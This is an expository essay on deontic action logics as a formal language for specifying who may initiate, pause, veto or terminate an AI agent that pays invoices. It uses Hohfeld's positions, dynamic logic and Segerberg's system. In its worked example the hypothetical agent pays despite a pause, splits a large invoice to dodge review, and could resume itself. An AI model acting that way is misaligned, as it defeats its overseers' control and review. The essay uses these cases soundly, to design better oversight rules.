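# Deontic action logics as a specification language for AI oversight rights

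## Oversight rights and the logic needed to state them

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from claims about obligation, permission and prohibition. Philosophers developed it with morality and law in mind, and since the 1980s computer scientists have used it to specify systems in which people or programs can break the rules. In a deontic action logic, the deontic operators apply to actions, such as paying a supplier, rather than to states of affairs, such as the supplier having the money.

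Deontic action logics could be used to specify who controls an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by choosing its own actions. Several people usually have some say over an agent, and the rules that set out who has what say tend to rely on ambiguous words like "may", "can" and "authority". In a formal language, the writer has to choose one meaning for each word, and a computer may be able to check the resulting rules.

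An *oversight right* is a party's normative position to initiate, pause, veto or terminate an AI agent's actions. A *norm* is a rule that makes an action obligatory, permitted or forbidden and that can be broken. A party's *normative position* covers what the norms allow it to do, what others owe it, and which norms it can change or keep others from changing. Initiating means starting a task, pausing means suspending it until someone resumes it, vetoing means stopping one proposed action before it takes effect, and terminating means ending the run permanently. An *overseer* is any party that holds an oversight right over the agent.

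### The payments example

A company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Four people work with the agent: a user who starts tasks, an operator who pauses and resumes them, an approver who may veto payments over €10,000, and a safety officer who can terminate the run. Seven types of act are enough to describe how the people and the agent interact.

| Act | Who performs it | What it does |
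|---|---|---|
| start | user | begins a task |
| pay | agent | sends money for one invoice |
| notify | agent | tells a named party about a proposed or completed action |
| pause | operator | suspends the task |
| resume | operator | lifts the suspension |
| veto | approver | stops one proposed payment over €10,000 |
| terminate | safety officer | ends the run for good |

Suppose the user starts a task with three invoices, for €400, €8,000 and €24,000. The agent pays the smallest and notifies the approver about the largest. The operator notices that the bank details on the €8,000 invoice look wrong and pauses the agent, but the agent pays that invoice anyway.

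Whether anyone has broken a rule depends on the company's policy, which reads, "The operator may pause the agent." That sentence can mean at least four things: that no norm forbids the operator to pause the agent, that the agent must comply, that the operator's order changes the agent's duties, or that nobody can take away the operator's ability to pause the agent.

### Hohfeld's eight positions

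The standard tool for separating these readings comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations and assumed that all legal relations reduce to rights and duties. He thought formal definitions of the basic relations were more or less useless, so he set the relations out in a scheme of opposites and correlatives and explained each by cases.

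Later writers have been more willing to give definitions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), a party has a *privilege* to do something if it has no duty not to do it, and a *claim* that another party do something if the other party owes it a duty to do so. A party has a *power* if it can alter its own or another party's positions, and an *immunity* if its positions cannot be altered by a given other party. Each of the four has a correlative, the position of the party on the other side of the relation, so there are eight positions in all.

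| Operator's position | Correlative position | "The operator may pause the agent" means | The €8,000 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| privilege | no-claim (user) | the operator does no wrong by pausing, and the user cannot complain | nothing follows about the agent |
| claim | duty (agent) | the agent owes the operator a suspension | the agent broke its duty |
| power | liability (agent) | the order gives the agent a duty it did not have before | a breach if the order came first, and none if the payment did |
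| immunity | disability (user) | the user cannot remove the operator's position | nothing follows, but the user cannot respond by locking the operator out |

The same eight terms also form pairs of opposites. A party has either a claim or a no-claim, a power or a disability, and an immunity or a liability. Privilege and duty are also opposites, but a privilege to do something excludes only a duty not to do it. Hohfeld's example is a landowner who has contracted to enter his own land, and so has both a privilege and a duty to enter. Similarly, an operator whose instructions require her to pause the agent at any sign of fraud has both a privilege and a duty to do so.

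Claim and power differ in the agent's position before anyone gives an order. They are easy to confuse because on either reading the agent ends up having to stop. Hohfeld discussed a Virginia statute under which men between twenty-one and sixty were "liable to serve as jurors". The statute created, in his words, "a liability to have a duty created", and the duty to serve arose only once the litigants and court officers had taken the necessary steps. He said that an innkeeper likewise has no standing duty to travellers, but any traveller can impose one by asking for a room and offering to pay.

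A claim can also exist without a power. The company might provide that the agent owes the operator a suspension whenever a supplier's bank details change. The operator would then have a claim without having to ask, but she still couldn't demand a suspension for any other reason. If she had a power, her order would determine when the agent had to suspend. Exercising a power often creates a claim. In *Rights and Practical Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Dong, Doder and colleagues analyse a patient's right to know his test results this way. His request obliges the doctor to inform him, and from then on he has a claim to the information.

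Power also differs from privilege, which is permission to act. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich observe in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* that computer systems generally treat permission to perform an action as the power to perform it. Their examples include the MySQL command that grants privileges to database users and the "allow" directives of the Apache web server. Institutions distinguish the two. Under canon law, a priest who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers but lacks permission to exercise them. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner who has contracted with one person not to sell to another can still transfer the land, but wrongs the first person if he does.

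Suppose the operator has promised the finance director not to pause the agent on the last day of the quarter, but pauses it that day anyway. On the most natural view, the order is valid, so the agent must stop, and the operator is accountable for breaking her promise. A system that stores a single yes or no under "may pause" cannot record both facts. It must either ignore the order or treat it as blameless, and both are bad for a safety control. The opposite case is more common, since anyone in the company may message the agent asking it to stop, but a request from most of them does not oblige it to do so.

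According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, privileges and powers concern what their holder does, whereas claims and immunities concern what other parties do or cannot do. "The operator may pause the agent" has the operator as its subject, which suggests a privilege or a power but doesn't show which. Most oversight rights worth having probably combine all four, and a company that also wants the claim and the immunity should add sentences naming the other parties. The immunity in particular needs a named party, since the operator might be immune against the user but still liable to lose her role by a decision of the board.

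### Possible worlds and standard deontic logic

Hohfeld's scheme sorts the readings but does not supply rules of inference. Most deontic logics base their rules on *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could be. In the payments example, a world specifies which invoices the agent has paid, whether a pause order is in force, and who has received notice of what. Relative to a given world, the acceptable worlds are those where everything obligatory in the given world holds. A proposition is obligatory in the given world if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none.

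*Standard deontic logic*, a descendant of a system that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951, is the logic that results. Its one basic operator is O, read "it is obligatory that" or "it ought to be that". With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", permission and prohibition are abbreviations: Pp stands for ¬O¬p, and Fp for O¬p. To ordinary propositional logic it adds two axioms and a rule, here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006):

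- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- Op → ¬O¬p. Obligations do not conflict.
- If p is a theorem, so is Op.

Here is an oversight rule in this language. Let *large* mean that a payment over €10,000 has gone out, and *noticed* that the approver had notice of it. Then

O(large → noticed)

is true when every acceptable world in which such a payment has gone out is one in which the approver had notice.

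The axiom against conflict rests on the requirement that from every world at least one world is acceptable. If Op and O¬p were both true, p and ¬p would both be true in that acceptable world, which is impossible. This is a serious restriction for a system with several overseers. If the user's instructions make it obligatory that the run continue and the safety officer's order makes it obligatory that the run end, standard deontic logic cannot represent a conflict of duties. The specification is contradictory, so every formula follows from it. One can avoid this by deciding in advance whose order prevails or by giving up the single operator. *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, by Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, uses several obligation operators, each tied to its own frame of reference. Opposed obligations are then consistent as long as they belong to different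 frames.

In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is true, but standard deontic logic does not have the corresponding theorem, Op → p. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "Obligations can be violated, and impermissible things do happen." The actual world therefore need not be one of the acceptable ones. Some of the system's theorems also sound wrong in plain English, and the most troublesome involve duties that arise after a breach.

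### What ought to be and what ought to be done

The deontic operator O applies to a proposition, which need not mention who must make it true. If *idle* means "the agent is making no payments", the formula Oidle is true when the agent ought to be idle, but it leaves open whether the agent must stop on its own, the operator must pause it, or the safety officer must step in. If the payments continue, the formula does not settle who is at fault.

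Horty (1996) argued in *Agency and obligation* that putting the person into the proposition, as in "it ought to be that the operator pauses the agent", still does not capture what we mean when we say what someone ought to do. He built a separate operator from a ranking of the person's available choices, using the notion of dominance from decision theory, and maintained that it gives better results. Meyer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for more practical reasons. They want "really different logics" for a system's ideal states and its ideal behaviour, together with a way of combining them.

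The combination matters because a rule about states can generate a rule about actions. The main example comes from overseas trade, where a bill of lading proves ownership of shipped goods. The rule about states is that if the carrier has the goods, the seller ought to have the bill. Two facts about actions are added. When the seller hands over the goods, the carrier has them, and a seller without a bill still has none if the carrier does not send it. It follows that while the seller has no bill, it is forbidden that the seller hand over the goods without the carrier's sending the bill.

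The same derivation works for the payments example. It starts from O(large → noticed) and adds two premises: paying a large invoice makes *large* true, and an approver who has had no notice still has none unless the agent notifies him. It follows that the agent must not pay a large invoice without notifying the approver, which is a norm the agent can follow or break. The added premises describe the effects of actions, which standard deontic logic cannot express.

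### Box and diamond

*Dynamic logic* does. Vaughan Pratt devised it in 1976 for reasoning about computer programs, and Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner published its propositional version in 1979. A model consists of states and labelled arrows between them. An arrow labelled *pause* from one state to another means that carrying out a pause in the first state can lead to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* gives the truth conditions of the two operators as follows, with α standing for any action:

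- [α]A is true in a state if A is true in every state that an α-arrow leads to from there.
- ⟨α⟩A is true in a state if A is true in at least one such state.

The first is the *box* and the second the *diamond*. Write *running* for "a task is under way", *paused* for "a pause order is in force", and ⊤ for a formula that is always true. An oversight formula with the box is

running → [pause]paused,

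which is true if every completed pause of a running agent leaves a pause order in force. One with the diamond is

running → ⟨pause⟩⊤,

which is true if a pause can be carried out whenever the agent is running.

A specifier needs both the box and the diamond formulas. If no α-arrow leaves a state, [α]A is true there for every A, since there are no resulting states in which A could fail. Suppose the operator's console has lost its connection, so that no pause is possible. The formula running → [pause]paused is still true, and an engineer who checked only that formula would certify a system that the operator cannot pause. The diamond formula rules this out, but it does not guarantee that a completed pause takes effect.

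The diamond records that an act is possible, not that anyone has a right to perform it. Hohfeld warned against confusing the two when he distinguished the physical power to do what a legal act requires from the legal power itself, and both from the privilege of doing what the act requires. An intruder who has stolen the operator's password makes ⟨pause⟩⊤ true without having any oversight right.

Actions can be combined. α;β is α followed by β, α ∪ β is a choice between them, and α\* is α repeated any finite number of times, including none. So

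[pause;(pay ∪ notify)\*]paused

is true if, after a pause, no series of payments and notices, however long, lifts the pause order. The agent cannot resume itself by carrying on with its work.

### Norms and hard constraints

The last formula allows for payments during a pause. A stricter specifier might want to exclude them altogether, and with ⊥ for a formula that is never true, dynamic logic can do it:

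[pause][pay]⊥.

No state satisfies ⊥, so this is true only if it is impossible to pay immediately after a pause. It is a *hard constraint*, meaning that any system in which such a payment can occur fails the specification. The corresponding norm forbids paying after a pause but leaves it possible.

The idea that computer specifications need norms as well as constraints came out of database design. A database has integrity constraints, which its data must always meet, and designers usually base them on what cannot happen in the world. A person's age never decreases, for example, so a record in which it does is an error. Meyer and colleagues, citing work from 1989, point out that other conditions are only desirable. Salaries ought not to fall, a borrower ought to return a library book within three weeks, and a bank account ought not to be overdrawn, but all of these norms are sometimes violated.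 A database that could not store an overdraft would be wrong about the account. Meyer and colleagues call such conditions "soft constraints" and ask that the system be able to represent a violation and signal it *as* a violation. The specification can then attach consequences to it. In their library example, a borrower who fails to return a book on time has to pay a $2 fine.

In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) turn this into a test of whether deontic logic is needed. It is needed when one has to make explicit the difference between what ought to be the case and what is. By the same test, a deontic operator is unnecessary if the company's payment software really does make payment impossible during a pause, because the formula above then describes the situation completely.

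A specification made up only of hard constraints gives no usable instructions for when the software fails and the agent gets round the block, which is when people most need them. If [pause][pay]⊥ is true, then so is [pause][pay]A for every formula A, for the same reason as before. So it is true both that the agent must notify the safety officer after a payment during a pause and that it must not. A norm keeps that case in the model and lets the specifier say what should happen next.

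Some rules also cannot be turned into constraints. The company can expect its approver to look at a notice within a day, but no software can make him do it, just as the library cannot control its borrowers. However, a norm by itself does not prevent violations. If the agent sends €24,000 to a fraudster's account, a record of the violation may not bring the money back, so a block is worth having for a payment of that size.

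So a careful specifier will often want both a constraint and a norm on the same matter, and the two need not cover the same actions. Sileno and colleagues describe digital markets in which software checks each transaction in advance, while fraudulent schemes spread over many transactions come to light mostly afterwards. These schemes are prohibited, but the infrastructure still makes them possible. Similarly, the agent could pay the €24,000 invoice in three instalments of €8,000. Each instalment is under the approver's limit, and a block on single payments over €10,000 would let all three through. The agent would still violate a norm against dividing an invoice to avoid review.

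## Permission and prohibition applied to actions

Von Wright's 1951 system applied deontic operators to types of act. It used the same symbols to combine acts as to combine propositions. Castro and Kulicki, in *Deontic Logics based on Boolean Algebra*, think this made it easy for his successors to apply the operators to propositions instead. Segerberg's *A Deontic Logic of Action* (1982) returned to acts and gave them a separate language.

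Segerberg's logic builds complex actions from basic ones such as *pause* and *pay*. The notation here follows *Deontic Action Logics*, by Areces, Cassano and colleagues, except that a minus sign replaces their bar for the complement.

- α ⊔ β is the choice between α and β.
- α ⊓ β is α and β done together.
- −α is the complement of α, which means doing something other than α.
- 0 is the impossible action, and 1 is the universal action, which covers everything anyone can do.

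The basic formulas are P(α) for "α is permitted", F(α) for "α is forbidden" and α = β for "α and β are the same action". They combine using the connectives ¬, →, ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"). P and F apply only to actions, so no formula expresses permission to permit something.

A model starts from a set of possible outcomes. Some are legal, some are illegal, none is both, and some may be neither. Each basic action corresponds to a set of outcomes, which are the different ways of doing it. Pausing the agent on a Monday morning is one outcome of *pause*, and pausing it on the last day of the quarter is another. The outcomes of α ⊔ β are those of either action, the outcomes of α ⊓ β are those the two actions share, and the outcomes of −α are all the rest. The truth conditions are then short:

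- P(α) is true if every outcome of α is legal.
- F(α) is true if every outcome of α is illegal.
- α = β is true if α and β have the same outcomes.

Segerberg adds three deontic axioms to the usual laws for propositions, equality and sets:

- D1: P(α ⊔ β) ↔ (P(α) ∧ P(β))
- D2: F(α ⊔ β) ↔ (F(α) ∧ F(β))
- D3: (P(α) ∧ F(α)) ↔ α = 0

D3 holds because no outcome is both legal and illegal, so an action can be both permitted and forbidden only if it has no outcomes. Segerberg proved that these axioms are enough to derive every formula true in all models.

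In this logic, an action can be neither permitted nor forbidden. The formula ¬P(pause) is true if at least one way of pausing is not legal, whereas F(pause) requires every way to be illegal. If the operator may pause on most days but not on the last day of the quarter, both P(pause) and F(pause) are false.

### Pausing while deleting the logs

P is a very demanding kind of permission. Let *delete* be the act of deleting the agent's logs, and suppose that the company's specification contains P(pause). Then:

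1. pause = pause ⊔ (pause ⊓ delete), because pausing while deleting the logs is already one way of pausing.
2. Replacing equals by equals in P(pause) gives P(pause ⊔ (pause ⊓ delete)).
3. By D1, P(pause ⊓ delete).

So permission to pause the agent entails permission to pause it while deleting the logs, or while doing anything else. Areces and colleagues give the example that permission to smoke entails permission to smoke and kill. They argue that P expresses *strong permission*, meaning that the action is permitted under all circumstances, and that the example sounds absurd only if P is read as the ordinary "may". This is a fair defence of the axioms, but very few permissions in a real policy are strong in this sense.

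Adding a prohibition does not help. If the company also writes F(delete), the same reasoning with D2 gives F(pause ⊓ delete), and D3 then gives pause ⊓ delete = 0. Together, the two norms imply that nobody *can* pause the agent while deleting the logs. This is false, and an engineer who believed it would see no reason to guard against the combination.

One can't simply drop D1, because it solves another problem. "The operator may pause or terminate the agent" normally means that she may do either, as she chooses. Philosophers call this *free choice permission*. Standard deontic logic handles it badly, because P(p ∨ q) does not entail Pq, and Pp entails P(p ∨ q), so someone with permission to post a letter also has permission to post it or burn it. With D1, P(pause ⊔ terminate) is true exactly when P(pause) and P(terminate) both are, which is the free choice reading. But pausing is itself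 a choice between pausing with and without deleting the logs. As long as equal actions are interchangeable, D1 therefore makes permission to pause entail permission to pause and delete the logs.

One repair is to use *weak permission*, which requires only that some way of doing the action is allowed. In Segerberg's logic the nearest formula is ¬F(α), which is true if some outcome of α is not illegal. (He proved that "some outcome of α is legal" is not definable, since an outcome may be neither legal nor illegal.) Weak permission to pause is compatible with F(delete), but it gives up free choice. If pausing is weakly permitted, so is "pause or terminate", even if every way of terminating is illegal. Weak permission also does not specify which ways of pausing the operator may use.

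Segerberg thought that weak and strong permission suit different situations, and he illustrated this with a game. Player 1, who wants a white marble, declares some sets of marbles permitted. Player 2 picks one of those sets, and an umpire gives Player 1 a marble from it. Player 1 can safely permit any set containing a white marble if the umpire is friendly, but should permit only all-white sets if the umpire is hostile. Segerberg advised people in command to give weak permissions to those they completely trust and strong permissions to those they completely distrust. An AI agent decides most of the details of its task itself, so by this advice a cautious company should give it strong permissions and describe the permitted actions narrowly enough that every way of doing them is acceptable.

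The other repair keeps strong permission but restricts it to a stated context. Meyer describes this solution, which he developed with Frank Dignum and Roel Wieringa, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a retrospective on his own approach. In his example, strong permission to fire a gun includes permission to fire it while aiming at the president. Under the repair, the writer of the rule must specify which actions are under consideration, and if aiming at the president is not among them, the permission does not cover it.

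In Segerberg's notation, P(pause ⊓ −delete) has much the same effect. It permits every way of pausing that does not delete the logs, and P(pause ⊓ delete) no longer follows. However, it still permits pausing while e-mailing the suppliers' bank details to a stranger. A context that lists what must not accompany an act excludes only what its writer thought of. Listing what may accompany the act and excluding everything else is safer, but it requires a complete list of the basic actions.

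### Acts that no rule mentions

Suppose the operator limits the agent to one payment an hour instead of pausing it. This act, which we can call *throttle*, does not appear in the company's policy. In some models that fit the policy, all outcomes of throttling are legal, in others they are all illegal, and in others they are neither. The policy therefore doesn't entail P(throttle), F(throttle) or the negation of either. So if a program fails to derive P(throttle), it doesn't follow that throttling isn't permitted.

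Legal theorists often close such gaps with the *closure principle*, that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Computer security more often uses *default-deny*, under which a system refuses any act that no rule permits. The corresponding formulas, ¬F(α) → P(α) and ¬P(α) → F(α), are equivalent to each other and to F(α) ∨ P(α), which means that α is either forbidden or permitted. Adding that formula for *throttle* therefore ensures that the act is forbidden or permitted but does not determine which.

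Default-deny depends on whether a permission is missing from the rules, which calls for a different kind of inference. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (Castro, Cassano and colleagues, 2019) adds *default rules* to Segerberg's logic, which license a conclusion as long as nothing contradicts it. In the paper's example, driving on a road is permitted, and by default overtaking is permitted wherever driving is. One may conclude that overtaking is permitted, but must withdraw that conclusion on learning that roadworks have made overtaking impermissible. The company could adopt a similar rule that permits throttling by default if pausing is permitted. It could also prohibit throttling by default, which would be default-deny for that act.

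Default-deny is probably the right choice for the agent's own actions, but it is less clearly right for the overseers. In an emergency, an operator might stop the agent in a way nobody foresaw, which would break the rules under default-deny.

Segerberg wanted to express the closure principle within his logic, but found that the obvious ways fail. The formula F(α) ∨ P(α) cannot hold for every action, because a choice between a legal act and an illegal one should be neither permitted nor forbidden. The universal action is such a choice, so the formula would hold for it only if everything were legal or everything were illegal. Making an exception for the universal action is not enough, because at most one possible action could then be forbidden, unless everything is.

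The principle makes more sense for individual outcomes, each of which could be required to be legal or illegal. But Segerberg proved that this requirement does not change which formulas are valid. In any model, we can replace each outcome with two copies. If the original was legal or illegal, both copies keep its status. If it was neither, one copy becomes legal and the other illegal. Every action that contains one copy also contains the other, so an action that contains a legal copy and its illegal counterpart is neither permitted nor forbidden, just as before. All formulas keep their truth values, and every outcome is now legal or illegal. The language cannot express the difference because it has no names for single outcomes.

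His own best candidate was to apply F(a) ∨ P(a) only to basic actions. Castro and Kulicki show that this has a bad consequence when two basic actions can be done together. If driving is permitted, so is driving while smoking. Smoking is therefore not forbidden, since otherwise driving while smoking would be both permitted and forbidden, and so by closure smoking is permitted. In the payments example, permission to pause the agent would likewise entail permission to delete its logs, even when the operator is not pausing the agent.

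### Two permissions and a finite list of actions

Later logicians solved this by making the list of basic actions finite. The language then has *atomic* actions, which specify whether each basic action happens. With *pause* and *delete* as the only basic actions, the atomic actions are pause ⊓ delete, pause ⊓ −delete, −pause ⊓ delete and −pause ⊓ −delete. Different atomic actions never overlap, so F(δ) ∨ P(δ) can hold for every atomic action δ without one action's status determining another's.

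Castro and Maibaum designed the deontic action logic in *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (2014) for reasoning about fault-tolerant programs. It has two permission operators, P for strong permission and P_w for weak permission, along with propositions such as *paused* and the box operator of dynamic logic. A model consists of worlds, events that lead from one world to another, and a relation specifying which events are permitted in which worlds. An event is in effect a set of basic actions that happen together, and each action corresponds to the set of events it takes part in.

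- P(α) is true in a world if every event of α is permitted there.
- P_w(α) is true in a world if at least one event of α is permitted there.

An event in a given world is either permitted or not, so there are no gaps, and F(α) can abbreviate ¬P_w(α). An atomic action has at most one event, so if it is weakly permitted, it is also strongly permitted.

In Castro and Maibaum's logic, permissions can change as events occur, whereas in Segerberg's an outcome's status is fixed. The formula [pause]¬P_w(pay) is true if, after a pause, no way of paying is permitted. Most other logics with a box operator define permission by whether an action leads to a violation, but Castro and Maibaum treat the permitted events as a separate part of the model.

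Some inferences depend on which basic actions are on the list. If *pause* and *delete* are the only ones, P_w(pause ⊓ −delete) entails P(pause ⊓ −delete), since there is only one way to pause without deleting the logs. Adding *notify* creates two ways, with and without a notice, and the entailment fails. Giving an agent a new tool could therefore invalidate conclusions already drawn from its policy. Castro and Maibaum show how to calculate the number of actions one must consider to be sure that a given formula holds however long the list becomes. They also prove that their method of checking validity needs only a modest amount of memory.

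Obligation is harder to define than permission. Segerberg considered the first two definitions in the table, and Castro and Maibaum's logic uses the third.

| Definition of O(α) | Meaning | Unwelcome consequence |
|---|---|---|
| F(−α) | every alternative to α is illegal | a duty to notify the approver entails a duty to notify him or delete the logs |
| ¬P(−α) | some alternative to α is not legal | if deleting the logs is forbidden, deleting them at night is obligatory |
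| P(α) ∧ F(−α) | α is legal in every form, and every alternative is illegal | only one action can be obligatory at a time |

If a duty to do α is defined as P(α) ∧ F(−α), it holds only when the legal outcomes are exactly the outcomes of α. An agent could then have both a duty to suspend its work and a duty to notify the operator only if suspending and notifying were the same action. The company can impose a single duty to do both together, but a duty to notify does not follow from it. Castro and Kulicki also describe a definition that Kulicki developed with Robert Trypuz, which adds a separate set of *required* outcomes to the model. This allows several duties to hold at once, but a duty no longer implies that the alternatives are forbidden. It seems necessary to check what any of the four definitions implies for the policy at hand before using it.

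### Permissions that need evidence

In 2025, Areces and colleagues reformulated Segerberg's logic using one algebra for actions and another for formulas, with P and F as functions from actions to truth values. Both algebras are Boolean in the original logic, which means they obey the ordinary laws of "and", "or" and "not". Either can be replaced by a *Heyting algebra*, the kind that fits intuitionistic logic. In that logic one may assert something only on the basis of evidence, so "φ or not φ" is not a law. Areces and colleagues prove completeness for each of the resulting systems, which they believe are the first intuitionistic deontic action logics.

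Their example for formulas concerns a driver, John, who is forbidden to drive if he has no licence. Suppose he is not forbidden to drive. Classical logic then yields the conclusion that he has a licence, though he may only be driving someone to hospital in an emergency. The same inference would be dangerous in the payments example. Suppose that paying a large invoice is forbidden if the approver has not approved it, and that the agent has established that paying it is not forbidden. Under classical logic, the agent may conclude that the approver has approved the payment, even if there is no record of approval. In the intuitionistic version, it follows only that the approval cannot be refuted, which is weaker than having the approval.

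The closure principle also splits into two formulas, F(a) ∨ P(a) and ¬F(a) → P(a). Suppose there is no conclusive evidence that an act is forbidden or that it is permitted. Then F(a) ∨ P(a) does not hold, because it needs evidence for one side or the other. But ¬F(a) → P(a) can still hold, because it only requires that a refutation of the prohibition would establish the permission. A company that wants every act to have a known status needs the first formula. Neither formula is the same as default-deny, since ¬P(a) requires a refutation of the permission, not merely a lack of evidence for it.

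With a Heyting algebra for actions, performing an action requires a plan for it, so "do it or do something else" need not cover every case. Areces and colleagues combine the two changes in the example of a cleaning robot with unreliable sensors, which may be unable to tell whether there is a doorway ahead or whether a sign forbids it to go through. Similarly, a payments agent that has lost contact with the operator's console can establish neither *paused* nor ¬*paused*. It could not apply rules that begin with either condition, so the company would need a default prohibition on paying in such cases. These logics do not yet have operators for doing one action after another or for repeating an action, which Areces and colleagues leave to future work.

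### The payments policy in formulas

Castro and Maibaum's language can express the basic permissions of the payments example. It has no numbers, so payments up to €10,000 and payments above that amount need separate names, *paySmall* and *payLarge*, and *pay* is the choice between them. Here *noticed* means that the approver has had notice of the large payment now proposed, and *vetoed* means that he has vetoed it.

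| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Nobody may delete the logs | F(delete) |
| No payments during a pause | paused → F(pay) |
| No large payment without notice to the approver | ¬noticed → F(payLarge) |
| No large payment after a veto | vetoed → F(payLarge) |
| Otherwise, small payments are permitted | ¬paused → P(paySmall ⊓ −payLarge ⊓ −delete) |
| Otherwise, large payments are permitted | (noticed ∧ ¬paused ∧ ¬vetoed) → P(payLarge ⊓ −delete) |
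| The other acts are permitted | P((start ⊔ notify ⊔ pause ⊔ resume ⊔ veto ⊔ terminate) ⊓ −pay ⊓ −delete) |

Each permission depends on what else is happening. The last formula needs −pay as well as −delete because different people's acts can be part of the same event. Without −pay, it would permit the safety officer to terminate the run even while the agent was making a payment during a pause. Such a payment is forbidden, so it would follow that nobody could terminate the run while the agent was making one, which is when the safety officer would most want to.

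In Hohfeld's terms, the permission to pause is only a privilege. The agent's duty to stop comes from the separate formula paused → F(pay). The formulas also don't specify who performs an act. The last one permits *resume* by anyone, so an agent could lift its own suspension without breaking the rules.

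## Defining norms by what an action leads to

An older approach than Castro and Maibaum's works out which actions are permitted from their results. In 1958, the American logician Alan Ross Anderson added a *violation marker*, V, to the logic of necessity. V is a proposition that is true in a state where someone has broken a norm, and on Anderson's definition something is obligatory if its absence necessarily implies V. In 1988, Meyer used dynamic logic to apply the idea to actions. His three definitions are:

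- F(α) is [α]V. An action is forbidden if every way of doing it leads to a violation.
- P_w(α) is ¬F(α), which is equivalent to ⟨α⟩¬V. An action is permitted if at least one way of doing it leads to no violation.
- O(α) is F(−α). An action is obligatory if not doing it is forbidden.

This is weak permission, hence the subscript. Strong permission would be [α]¬V. The specifier only has to write down when actions make V true. For example, paused → [pay]V means that paying is forbidden during a pause. Meyer and his colleagues later gave each norm its own marker, which helps with duties that arise after a breach.

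The laws of dynamic logic now yield laws for norms. For example, doing α and then β always leads to a violation exactly when every way of doing α leads to a state where doing β always leads to a violation. So F(α;β) is equivalent to [α]F(β). The table gives the laws for sequences, choices and joint actions, where α & β means doing α and β in the same step.

| Law | In the payments example |
|---|---|
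| F(α;β) ↔ [α]F(β) | resuming and then paying is forbidden if paying is forbidden however the operator resumes the task |
| P_w(α;β) ↔ ⟨α⟩P_w(β) | notifying and then paying is permitted if some way of notifying leaves payment permitted |
| O(α;β) ↔ O(α) ∧ [α]O(β) | a duty to suspend work and then notify the operator is a duty to suspend, and a duty to notify once work has stopped |
| F(α ∪ β) ↔ F(α) ∧ F(β) | "pay or delete the logs" is forbidden only if both acts are |
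| P_w(α ∪ β) ↔ P_w(α) ∨ P_w(β) | "pause or terminate" is permitted if at least one of the two is |
| O(α) ∨ O(β) → O(α ∪ β) | a duty to notify the approver entails a duty to notify him or delete the logs |
| F(α) ∨ F(β) → F(α & β) | if deleting the logs is forbidden, so is pausing while deleting them |
| P_w(α & β) → P_w(α) ∧ P_w(β) | if paying while notifying is permitted, so is paying |
| O(α & β) ↔ O(α) ∧ O(β) | a duty to suspend and notify at once is the same as having both duties |

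The laws for joint actions avoid two problems with strong permission. The company can permit pausing and forbid deleting the logs without implying that nobody can do both at once, and the agent can have several duties at the same time. But weak permission still lacks free choice. It is also a poor instruction for an agent, because if paying is permitted only together with a notice, P_w(pay) is still true, and an agent that relied on that formula alone might pay without notifying anyone.

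Several of these laws hold only under conditions on α and β, because of the way Meyer interprets −α.

### Not doing an action

In Segerberg's logic, −α covers all the outcomes outside α. In dynamic logic an action corresponds to arrows between states, so the obvious counterpart of −α would be an arrow between any two states that α does not connect. Broersen (2004), in *Action negation and alternative reductions for dynamic deontic logics*, objected that this is much too broad. "Notify or don't notify" would lead to every state, including states that no action can bring about, such as one where the supplier never sent an invoice. A duty to notify would then require V to be true in many irrelevant states. This kind of negation can also make the logic undecidable.

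Meyer had two other reasons for rejecting it. One is that different actions can have the same effect. An e-mail and a chat message might both leave the approver informed, and someone who sends the chat message has refrained from sending the e-mail. If actions are only pairs of states, however, the two messages are the same action. The other reason concerns sequences. A person can fail to do α followed by β either by not doing α or by doing α and then not doing β, so Meyer wanted this equation:

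−(α;β) = −α ∪ (α;−β)

The law for obligatory sequences follows from it. O(α;β) is F(−α ∪ (α;−β)), which splits into F(−α) and F(α;−β). These are O(α) and [α]O(β), respectively.

To get this equation, Meyer interprets each action as a set of *traces*. A step is a non-empty set of basic actions that happen together, and a trace is an infinite sequence of steps. The action *notify* corresponds to all traces whose first step includes notifying, whatever else happens in that step or later. The action −*notify* corresponds to all traces whose first step does not include notifying. A choice between two actions has all the traces of either one, and a joint action has only the traces the two share.

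An infinite trace has no final state to check for a violation, so Meyer looks for V at the end of the trace's *significant* part, the shortest opening stretch that settles whether the trace belongs to the action. If *notify* and *pay* are the only basic actions, there are three possible steps: n (notify only), p (pay only) and b (both).

1. The significant parts of *notify* are n and b, because the first step settles the matter.
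2. The significant parts of notify;pay are np, nb, bp and bb. The first step must include a notice and the second a payment.
3. The significant parts of −(notify;pay) are p, nn and bn. An agent that starts by paying without a notice has already failed, whereas one that starts with a notice fails only if it does not pay in the second step.

So O(notify;pay) is true if V is true after p, after nn and after bn. This seems right, since it places each breach at the moment when the agent can no longer comply.

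The drawback is that some ordinary laws fail. Every trace belongs to pay ∪ −pay, so its significant part is empty, and V is checked before anything has happened. F(pay ∪ −pay) is therefore true only if there is already a violation, even if paying and not paying would both lead to one, which makes this case an exception to the law for forbidden choices.

Broersen still used arrows but counted only those that the available actions provide. Not notifying then means doing something else that the agent can do. The set of available arrows may include only single actions or also sequences of them. Broersen's approach handles repeated actions better than Meyer's but still has trouble with sequences. Ju and van Eijck point out in *To Do Something Else* that doing α and then β can count as a way of not doing α. An agent that suspends its work and then notifies the operator ends in a different state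 from one that only suspends its work, so it might count as having refrained from suspending it.

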